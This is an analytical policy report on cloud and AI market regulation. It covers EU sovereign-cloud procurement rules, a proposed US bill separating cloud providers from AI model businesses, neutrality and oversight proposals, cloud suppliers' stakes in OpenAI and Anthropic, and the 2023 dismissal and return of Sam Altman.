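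In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the scheme is meant to mobilise €20 billion of public and private money. That is about $23 billion at Mondaq's exchange rate, less than Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for OpenAI's Abilene campus alone. New European capacity would also take years to build, but public bodies would have at most 12 months to leave an unsuitable provider.

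To be certified, providers would also have to pay for audits and separate staff, and would probably pass some of this cost on to public customers. The Commission predicts that cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing will compensate public bodies. The exceptions for missing services and disproportionate cost would limit the damage. But if public bodies used these exceptions mainly for advanced AI, the hyperscalers would keep the workloads for which Europe depends on them most.

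Ownership limits could also weaken competition. If only two providers qualify for a level 3 contract, each can charge more than it could if it had to compete with the whole market, and the assurance levels include no price control or duty to serve. Supporters reply that steady public demand would create new competitors. They can cite the impact assessment, which notes that early government contracts, such as the CIA's $600 million deal with Amazon in 2013, helped American providers grow. But those providers were early in a new market, and European providers would be trying to catch up in an established one.

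Ownership rules also face an objection under trade law. The EU and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, which bars governments from treating one local supplier worse than another because of its foreign ownership when they award contracts the agreement covers. The agreement has exceptions for essential security and public order. Linking levels 2 to 4 to public order makes the public-order exception easier to invoke, but the EU would probably still have to show that a particular contract needs an ownership rule rather than just encryption or separate administration. That would be easier to show for a police database than for a museum's booking system, which could use level 1.

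The Act would restrict who can win these contracts, but it would also speed up permits for new data centres in Europe without limiting who may build them. According to Digital Magazin, the European Pirate Party has warned that this could strengthen the large American companies.

### The Parliament's draft changes

Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, who lead the European Parliament's work on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. They warned that the Commission's version would allow "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They want accredited auditors and common standards, so that a certificate means the same in every member state.

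The draft report's largest change would require private operators in critical sectors to assess their need for sovereign services, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The Commission's version would make these assessments voluntary, but would allow the Commission to require them later. The requirements would cover only critical activities. An electricity company, for instance, might need level 3 for the system that controls its network but could keep its payroll on an ordinary American cloud if it separated the two effectively. A fixed EU list of sectors would also replace much of the member states' discretion over which activities need which level.

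The estimates of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% cover only government data, so this change could considerably expand the market for levels 2 to 4. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* reports that the draft would also have public bodies buy more from European providers. Van Lanschot argues that European companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies.

The draft is not yet the Parliament's position. Its committees scheduled a debate for 1 December 2026 and have provisionally planned a vote for mid-March 2027, with a full Parliament vote in April. The Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states' governments. Mondaq reports a target of late 2027 for final adoption. Member states would have a year after the law enters into force to complete their first assessments, so on that schedule few public bodies would have to change providers before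 late 2028.

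## A proposed US law separating cloud services from AI models

In September 2025, Ramzanali proposed an American law that would regulate cloud providers mainly by what other businesses their owners have, whereas the European rules on sovereign clouds depend mainly on where the owners are based. Under his sample bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could no longer own both a cloud service and the AI models that run on it. The bill would also bar control by investors from hostile countries, require providers to treat customers equally and designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. Ramzanali attached it to a policy paper to show that Congress could turn his recommendations into law.

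### Where the bill draws the line

The bill uses definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides cloud services into three types:

- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents processors, storage and networks and installs its own software.
- Platform as a service: the provider also manages the operating system and supplies programming tools, and the customer brings its own application.
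- Software as a service: the customer uses a finished program, such as web-based email.

The bill would bar a company that sells cloud infrastructure or platforms from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells, offers or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service. The ban would start 12 months after the bill became law. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations, for example to predict when a disk will fail, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers.

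Ramzanali chose this line because AI models and online software depend on infrastructure and platforms, which he considers the most standardised parts of the cloud. He keeps the two together because the boundary between them is blurred. The bill has no rule on chips, so Amazon's cloud business could keep designing its own.

The wording covers much more than AI labs. Amazon's online shop uses AI models, so Amazon could not comply just by selling its lab. It would have to give up its whole cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Ramzanali intends this, since he describes a standalone AWS that shares no staff or directors with Amazon.

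The ban would also affect model hosting. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a service through which cloud customers can use models from several developers. In mid-2025, Google's service offered more than 130 models and Microsoft's more than 1,700. Read literally, the bill would stop a separated cloud company from running such a service, even if it offered only other companies' models. Customers could still rent chips and run a downloadable model themselves, or use an independent host, but they would lose a convenient source of models. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, consider such services good for competition.

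### Who would have to split

The bill covers any company, however small, that offers infrastructure or platforms to others. It excludes private clouds, meaning computers a company uses only for itself.

| Company | What it does with its computers | Would it have to split? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rents them to customers and runs its own AI products on them | Yes |
| Meta | Uses them for its own models and apps | No |
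| SpaceX | Trains its Grok models on them and rents some to other labs | Yes, unless it stops renting them out |

An AI lab that built data centres only for its own models would, like Meta, be outside the bill. So, normally, would a lab that rents its chips from others, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. But both companies also sell tools to software developers, and Synergy Research Group already counts part of their business as a cloud platform. If a court agreed with that classification, they would have to give up either those tools or their models.

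Ramzanali exempts private clouds because companies of every size still run their own computers, and he does not think private clouds distort the market. He accepts that the exemption lets a developer such as Meta combine models and data centres. It also lets companies comply by no longer serving outsiders, so a law meant to widen access to compute could reduce the amount available to rent. Amazon and Microsoft are unlikely to stop serving outsiders, since each earned more than $100 billion a year from cloud services when Ramzanali wrote. SpaceX might find it cheaper to stop renting out compute than to sell its lab, and Anthropic would then lose a supplier. Meta would have a reason never to rent out spare chips.

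Exempting companies below a minimum size would reduce this risk. Ramzanali rejects such an exemption, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. His first reason is weaker for AI than for the cloud in general, since Meyers and Bourreau list eight smaller companies that specialise in AI compute, including CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Nebius.

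### The tests of control

Under the bill, an investor controls a company if it has any of the following:

- 25% or more of the stock
- a right to 25% or more of the profits
- a right to 25% or more of the assets if the company is dissolved
- the power to appoint 25% or more of the directors

In addition to these percentages, the bill uses a functional test from the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign takeovers. The test is whether a party has the power to decide a company's important matters by any means, including contracts and informal agreements to act together.

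The proposal's several tests make it harder to evade than a single test would. When Ramzanali wrote, Microsoft had a claim to 49% of OpenAI's future profits up to a limit, which would have exceeded the profit threshold regardless of how many shares it held. The stock test does not count votes, so a founder with 15% of the shares and 64% of the votes would pass it, but would fail the test on directors because those votes could elect the whole board. A licence like TikTok's is harder to classify, because a royalty on revenue is a cost to the licensee and may not count as a right to profits. The functional test could cover it if the licence gave the supplier power over important decisions.

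The ban on owning both a cloud and an AI business can apply to an investor that doesn't control the company. A beneficial interest is enough, and an investor has one if it can affect the company's strategic decisions or has access to its competitively sensitive information. In 2025 Google's parent Alphabet had about 14% of Anthropic, well below 25%. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs included rights to information and some control. Google's cloud business could not keep a stake with such rights. It is less clear whether it could keep purely passive shares, because the bill also bans "owning" an AI business without defining the word.

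The rule also restricts AI developers' stakes in cloud companies, since anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud company counts as a cloud company. OpenAI, for example, has invested in CoreWeave and rents chips from it. If that stake let OpenAI influence CoreWeave's strategy, OpenAI would have to give up either the stake or its models. The CFTC's proposed caps for clearing houses limited only customers' stakes in their supplier, while Ramzanali's bill also limits a supplier's stakes in its customers, which are more common in AI.

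Amazon could comply by giving its shareholders shares in a new, independent AWS. A fund with 8% of both companies could keep both stakes if it had no influence over strategy or access to confidential information. A founder with real influence over both would have to choose between them.

After the split, no director, executive, employee or contractor of the cloud company could also hold any of these roles at the separated business. This would prevent someone from working for both companies and sharing one's plans with the other. But an AWS executive could resign and immediately join Amazon's AI lab, because the bill has no waiting period like the one for managers of European grid subsidiaries.

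### Foreign adversaries and American directors

The bill would bar a cloud company from knowingly letting a "foreign adversary" control it. When Ramzanali wrote, the US government's list of foreign adversaries included only China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. The ban would cover these governments, their citizens and the companies they control.

The bill's 25% cap applies to the combined stakes of all such investors. If a Chinese company held 15% of a provider and a Russian citizen held 12%, the provider would break the law even if the two investors had no connection to each other. A Canadian fund's 60% stake would not count toward the cap, although CFIUS could review the purchase. France's SecNumCloud rules are much broader because they limit companies from every country outside the EU. The word "knowingly" could weaken the American ban, because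 a listed company may not know who is behind an investment fund.

Every director of a cloud company would have to be an American citizen. Directors could not also be citizens of an adversary country or work for a company that such a country controls. Ramzanali based the citizenship rule on one for federally chartered banks. His version has no exception for foreign companies, so a French provider that rents servers to Americans might need an entirely American board. Congress would probably have to limit the rule to American subsidiaries.

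The bill does not require any director to be independent of management, owners or customers. A separated AWS could fill its board with its own executives or with people who hold shares in its largest customers.

### The case for separation

Narechania and Sitaraman favour separation largely because a regulator can see who owns a business more easily than it can detect favouritism. Ramzanali adds evidence that favouritism occurs. The FTC's study found that hyperscalers gave lower prices to business partners, especially AI labs in which they had invested. One hyperscaler prioritised a large AI partner over a start-up when supplying scarce chips. In August 2025, the only leading closed models on each hyperscaler's own hosting service came from labs in which it had a financial stake. Customers could get GPT-5 directly through Microsoft, Claude through Amazon and Google, and Gemini only through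 Google.

These findings show that the conflict of interest affects real decisions, but not how often, because the evidence on scarce chips is a single case.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, has also argued that separation stops a company from using profits in one market to dominate the next. Ramzanali similarly argues that large cloud profits help the parent companies steer the AI market, drawing on a 2025 report by Max von Thun and Claire Lavin of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. AWS, for example, earned about 60% of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025. Von Thun and Lavin also describe how a conglomerate can use one business to win customers for another. Amazon reportedly would not carry the HBO Max streaming service on its Fire TV devices until the owner, WarnerMedia, extended its AWS contract, a demand that an independent AWS could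 not have made.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, would consider more kinds of separation. Its paper *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. It also suggests keeping developers of those models out of related markets and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The restriction on model developers could force OpenAI to separate ChatGPT from the models behind it, which Ramzanali's bill would not do. AI Now prefers fixed rules to antitrust cases because a case usually begins after the harm has occurred.

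Ramzanali also argues that shareholders might gain from a split. Some companies hesitate to rent cloud services from a competitor, so an independent AWS could win customers that Amazon cannot. Investors also sometimes value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. But the boards of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could have split their companies voluntarily and have not, which suggests that any gain is small or uncertain.

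### The objections

Meyers and Bourreau make the most detailed case for restraint, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the project, but the views are the authors' own. Several of their findings count against a forced split, though they do not discuss one.

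A large cloud company can use the same land, power and water for ordinary cloud services, AI compute and its own products. If demand for one falls, another can use the capacity, which makes building a new data centre less risky. A separated AWS would keep its ordinary and AI customers but lose the guaranteed demand from the rest of Amazon. Cloud companies can also design chips and models together, but this does not always require one owner. Microsoft designed its Maia chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed. In both cases the cloud company had invested billions in the lab, so these examples don't prove that companies with no shared ownership would cooperate as closely.

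Capital might also cost more after a split. Meyers and Bourreau cite an estimate that cloud companies would invest about $250 billion in AI in 2025. A hyperscaler can pay for part of its data centres from advertising, software or retail profits, whereas lenders to a standalone cloud company would depend on a single business for repayment. AWS, however, earns most of Amazon's profit and could finance much of its own growth, so Amazon's AI lab would probably lose more from the split than AWS would. A smaller cloud division that relied on its parent's money would be worse off than AWS.

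Competition among clouds may already limit favouritism, because a lab with several suppliers can move some of its work if one of them treats it badly. Meyers and Bourreau list 13 AI developers, eight of which used more than one of the five cloud companies compared. OpenAI agreed an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave despite its partnership with Microsoft, and that partnership has become less exclusive over time. But Meyers and Bourreau also report that the three hyperscalers won almost all new AI projects in the public cloud. All three develop their own models, so a lab that moves from one to another still rents from a competitor.

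Opponents of heavier regulation think that competition is enough. Discourse Magazine's *How to Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* favours rules that encourage investment, keep costs low and leave companies free to offer different services. A Discourse Magazine newsletter notes that Amazon and Microsoft followed Google in dropping the fees they charged customers to move their data elsewhere, though it acknowledges that they may also have wanted to avoid regulators' attention. Ramzanali doubts that the change achieved much, because Microsoft can charge customers more for Office licences if they leave its cloud.

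Meyers and Bourreau prefer to judge conduct case by case. A discount can lower a young lab's costs or lock it in, depending on the conditions, and a general ban would remove the benefit along with the harm. They suggest making it easier for users to take their data and history to another AI service. They also want authorities to be ready to act quickly if hyperscalers close services that are now open. The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. FERC found that no later ruling could recover a lost short-term sale of electricity, and a lab that loses access to chips for six months may fall a model generation behind.

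The published evidence more clearly supports supervising how hyperscalers allocate scarce chips than breaking them up within 12 months. FERC gave utilities five years just to sell voting stakes in grid operators. Amazon would have one year to separate a business with hundreds of products and decide who gets the software, staff and buildings that its divisions share.

### Equal treatment by clouds and model providers

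The sample bill would also impose a neutrality rule, which could apply with or without a split. A cloud company could not discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in access, price or quality of service, and would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. When supply is short, it could not favour affiliates or companies in which it has invested. It also could not use customers' private data to develop competing products. The rule would not create a full duty to serve, because a provider could still refuse a whole category of customers if it treated them all alike.

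The bill does not define "similarly situated" or set a method for sharing scarce chips. Suppose a provider has 10,000 available chips and two labs each ask for all of them. The provider could not prefer the lab in which it owns shares, but it would still have to decide whether to split the chips equally, serve the first lab to apply or choose the lab with the more urgent work.

The bill also bans volume discounts, discounts for committed spending, free credits and free trials. Ramzanali argues that such offers hide the real price and make customers reluctant to switch. Meyers and Bourreau think discounts are generally good for competition but would examine those that require a very high minimum spend. For AI compute, a complete ban could conflict with the bill's other aims. A separated cloud company would lose its parent's guaranteed demand and depend more on long contracts to finance new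 buildings, but the ban would prevent it from offering customers a lower price for committing to them.

Another objection concerns security. The Cipher Brief's *Tech Antitrust Bill Could Expose the Cloud to Foreign Threats* criticises an earlier bill against discrimination by large platforms, which Ramzanali cites as a precedent. It warns that Chinese companies could use such a law to demand access to secure cloud services of American banks, energy companies and defence agencies. Ramzanali's bill would bar companies controlled by a foreign adversary from suing under it and order the Commerce Department to complete a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of certain foreign customers. But its neutrality rule has no exception for adversaries, so a regulator would have to decide whether a Chinese lab and an American one are similarly situated.

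The sample bill would not stop an AI lab from cutting off a company that builds products on its models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose a separate rule for that in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, an article published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The article cites an estimate that businesses paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, about three times as much as the year before.

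| Question | Sample bill for clouds | Brookings proposal for models |
|---|---|---|
| May the provider own a business that competes with its customers? | No, if it sells or uses AI or online software | Yes |
| May it charge similar customers different prices? | No | Only if the difference is not unjust |
| May it refuse a customer for being a competitor? | No, if it serves similar customers | No |
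| May it copy products by using customers' data? | No | No |

Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a competitor. Ramzanali and Wheeler also warn about Cursor, a rival coding tool that offers models from several labs. They expected SpaceX, which has its own models, to buy Cursor, and it has since done so. The purchase gives Cursor a reason to favour SpaceX's models and gives SpaceX a reason to treat other coding tools worse.

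The word "unjust" leaves model providers more freedom than the sample bill leaves cloud companies. A lab could presumably still charge large customers less or suspend a customer it suspects of planning a cyberattack. It could also use security as a pretext to cut off a competitor, and the article does not explain who would decide whether the cutoff was unjust, or how quickly. Ramzanali and Wheeler call for neutrality laws from Congress or the states. They note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the EU's rules for large digital platforms to generative AI services.

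### What critical-infrastructure status would change

The sample bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to designate cloud computing as a critical infrastructure sector. The United States already has 16 such sectors, including energy, finance and information technology. Ramzanali thinks the cloud needs its own designation because so many of the other sectors depend on it, and cloud failures have grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

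Designation would help agencies and companies share information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security could track important data centres, and federal agencies would coordinate more closely. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to allocate cloud capacity for defence. In a chip shortage, this might put a military project ahead of an AI lab's order.

Designation as critical infrastructure would not by itself cap shareholdings, change a board, set prices or create a duty to serve. Banks and power companies follow strict rules because other laws impose them, and that status adds mostly voluntary cooperation. If Congress passed only this part of the bill, Amazon could keep its AI lab and favour it as before.

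### Who would enforce such rules

The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the sample bill and ask a court to stop a violation. The bill would create no new agency. Customers could also sue for three times their losses plus legal costs. Private lawsuits would help if regulators were slow to act, though fear of retaliation could deter customers from suing, as it did on the electric grid.

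Most oversight proposals from 2026 concern safety instead. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private, government-supervised industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under SEC supervision. Google and the head of its AI lab, Demis Hassabis, have backed similar plans. In July 2026, the White House was reviewing a version, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would make the SEC the supervisor. Thomas would instead build the supervisor from the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

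All developers of frontier models would have to follow the body's rules. Its staff would audit how developers train, test and monitor their models, including those used only internally. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the industry body's board by two or three. Under FINRA's definition, an independent governor has no material business relationship with a member company. Member companies would elect the industry governors, while a new independent governor would need support from a majority of each group already on the board. Only the board could remove a governor of either kind. These safeguards are stronger than the 35% quota of public directors that the CFTC proposed for clearing houses. Thomas wants them partly because AI companies that own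 shares in one another might vote together. They apply only to the industry body's board, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their own directors and shareholders.

Cloud companies would pay for the body through a levy on compute, even those that developed no frontier models and so had no vote. They would also have to refuse to host any closed foreign model that the body had not certified. A neutrality law would need an exception for such refusals.

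Senator Mark Warner introduced two bills in July 2026 as part of a wider package on AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes both:

- The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could recommend changes but could not block the release. A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a warning from the Attorney General and seven days to comply.
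- The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would make data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more report their use of water and electricity. States could choose to enforce these duties, but the draft names no federal agency to collect fines where they do not. It would also deny a tax break to AI data centres that did not meet a green-building standard.

As the law firm King & Spalding describes them, neither bill limits who may own an AI company or sit on its board. The firm also thinks neither is likely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. The data-centre reports would be public, but they would cover energy, water and land use, not who owns the chips. A regulator enforcing Ramzanali's separation rule would have to get that information from the companies.

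## OpenAI and Anthropic: compute suppliers as shareholders, and independent boards

Ramzanali's bill would make a cloud company give up any stake in an AI lab that brings influence over the lab's strategy or access to its confidential information. The largest such stakes are in OpenAI and Anthropic, and they don't let the suppliers choose the directors. The suppliers have influence in other ways, mainly because the labs need chips. Both labs also have boards that must serve a public purpose. OpenAI's board tested its independence in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

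### The suppliers' stakes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to disclose its main shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Other reports give slightly higher figures, 14.7% and 13.7%, which come from a draft that Anthropic filed before it set the final price.

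Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock in Anthropic, which has the same claim on profits as the ordinary Class A shares but no vote. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives figures from the draft showing that Amazon's 14.7% of the company was 33.9% of Class N, so the class made up about 43% of all shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gains a vote that Amazon and Google do not have.

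Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic also limit their stakes. Google's ceiling is 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. Infobae describes a 12% limit on what Amazon may own, while Lichtenberg describes a limit on converting notes once Amazon's stake exceeds 12%. Lichtenberg's description fits better because Amazon already has more than 12%, although the contract may count shares differently from the prospectus. Amazon chose not to waive the limit, but because it could have, the limit does little to protect Anthropic or Amazon's other customers.

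Chip companies own part of Anthropic too. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that seven suppliers bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) adds that these shares have no votes and that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion. At $83 a share, Nvidia's purchase comes to about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the company. Its total stake is probably larger, because in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion at a much lower price.

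OpenAI's ownership is less well documented. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). After a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gives these figures, but they are probably out of date because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. New shares worth $122 billion would make up about 14% of the company, so Microsoft's stake would fall to about 23% if it bought none of them.

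Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in that round and Nvidia $30 billion. At the $852 billion valuation, those sums would buy stakes of 5.9% and 3.5%. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, no votes | up to $50 billion agreed in 2026 |
| Google | 13.4%, no votes | none reported |
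| Microsoft | up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus part of the private sale | about 27% in October 2025, probably less since |
| Nvidia | at least 0.9%, no votes | $30 billion agreed in 2026 |

### Exclusivity and spending commitments

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier for years after its first investment in 2019. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from other suppliers if Microsoft declined. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

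Anthropic has spread its business more widely. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner but also offers its Claude models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds (Anthropic, 2026). It has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage" (prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a draft also listed $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

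These sums are much larger than the suppliers' investments. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and will receive at least six times as much in cloud spending. Google has put in about $33 billion and will receive nearly four times as much. If Google's service deteriorated, Anthropic might have a claim for breach of contract, but it could not simply move its $121.3 billion in spending to another provider, as a customer that pays for each month's use could.

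The cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. According to Lichtenberg, these sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, four times their share in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this arrangement lets the providers see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may put their own need for chips first, or the needs of competitors in which they have invested. Amazon has invested in one such competitor, OpenAI.

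Anthropic has some bargaining power. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it no longer depends on Amazon or Google for money. Each company would lose a very large customer if Anthropic placed its next order elsewhere, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would cost both of them billions of dollars.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It drew on internal documents that the FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over. The cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the lab's revenue. They also had rights to be consulted, some rights of control and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of each investment on that investor's cloud.

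If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab that must spend $3 billion of it on that company's chips, the investor gets shares worth $4 billion, but $3 billion comes back to its group as revenue. It also gains a customer whose software engineers will spend the next few years adapting to its hardware. The FTC's staff thought such terms could make it harder for labs to switch, give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked, and leave other developers with less access to chips and engineers. To protect business secrets, the staff's report does not identify which partnership contained many of the terms. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

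British and European authorities faced the narrower question of whether a partnership counted as a merger they could review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which requires much less than control. The CMA may examine any stake of 15% or more, and can also find influence in board seats or commercial dependence. Google's 14.99% ceiling is just below that figure, though it may have been set for another reason.

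The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But it could investigate only if Microsoft had since gained actual control of OpenAI's policy, and it found that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's compute. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had closed its inquiries into Anthropic in 2024, after finding that Google had no material influence over the company and that Anthropic's British business was too small for a review of Amazon's investment.

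The EU's merger rules apply only when there is a lasting change of control, meaning decisive influence. In June 2024 the European Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, so the rules did not apply. The UK's competition authority found that the partnership gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI, but neither authority ordered any change to it.

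### Why Microsoft gave up its observer seat

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, an overlap called an interlocking directorate. The law applies if each company has capital and retained profits above a threshold, now a little over $50 million, and it doesn't require proof that the overlap harmed competition. The FTC and the Justice Department believe that it also applies when a company places different representatives on the boards of two competitors.

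An exemption applies when the competing business is small, for instance if it brings in less than 2% of either company's sales. This favours conglomerates. A company with $250 billion in sales could sell $4 billion of products that compete with a lab's, or 1.6% of its total, and still share a director with the lab.

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft had no representative on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman that November. After Altman returned, Microsoft received an observer seat, which let its representative attend meetings and see board papers but not vote.

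Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, eight months after getting it. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and no longer needed an observer. Apple, which had reportedly been about to receive a similar seat, did not take one. Neither company cited antitrust law, but the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission were all examining Microsoft's influence at the time. Three weeks later, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report for the first time, which would have made the seat harder to defend.

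Section 8 does not mention observers, but the FTC and the Justice Department suggested in a January 2025 filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the ban could cover them. An observer learns the same secrets as a director, so the distinction matters little if the purpose is to keep competitors from sharing plans.

Microsoft lost little when it gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. It kept its stake, its licence and OpenAI's cloud business, and OpenAI promised regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Banning shared directors removes one way for a supplier to get information about a lab, but a supplier that runs the lab's computers and resells its models has several others.

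### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit corporation controlled the group of companies that owned OpenAI's business. The non-profit had no shareholders, and its board chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no vote on the board. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that it would be wise to treat their money as if it were a donation.

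The board had shrunk to six people by that November. Its members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. In their statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft heard about it minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

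Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs, and one of its senior executives publicly promised to match their pay. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

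The staff were loyal to Altman and also had a financial interest. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

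The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its powers and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the findings.

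On one reading, the board did its job badly. It had no permanent successor ready, had not prepared its largest partner and gave the staff no reasons. Publishing its evidence on the first day might have kept some employees on its side. WilmerHale's findings support this view, though the new board commissioned the firm and chose what to publish.

Toner and McCauley drew a different conclusion in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that no internal governance can reliably withstand profit incentives, so governments have to regulate AI labs. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary, and defended the new board's record on safety.

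Others saw the staff revolt as a healthy check on four people who answered to nobody. This argument has some force, since nearly all the employees opposed a decision that the board would not explain. But the employees also had a job offer from Microsoft and a share sale at risk, so their letter is weak evidence of what they would have thought of the decision on its merits.

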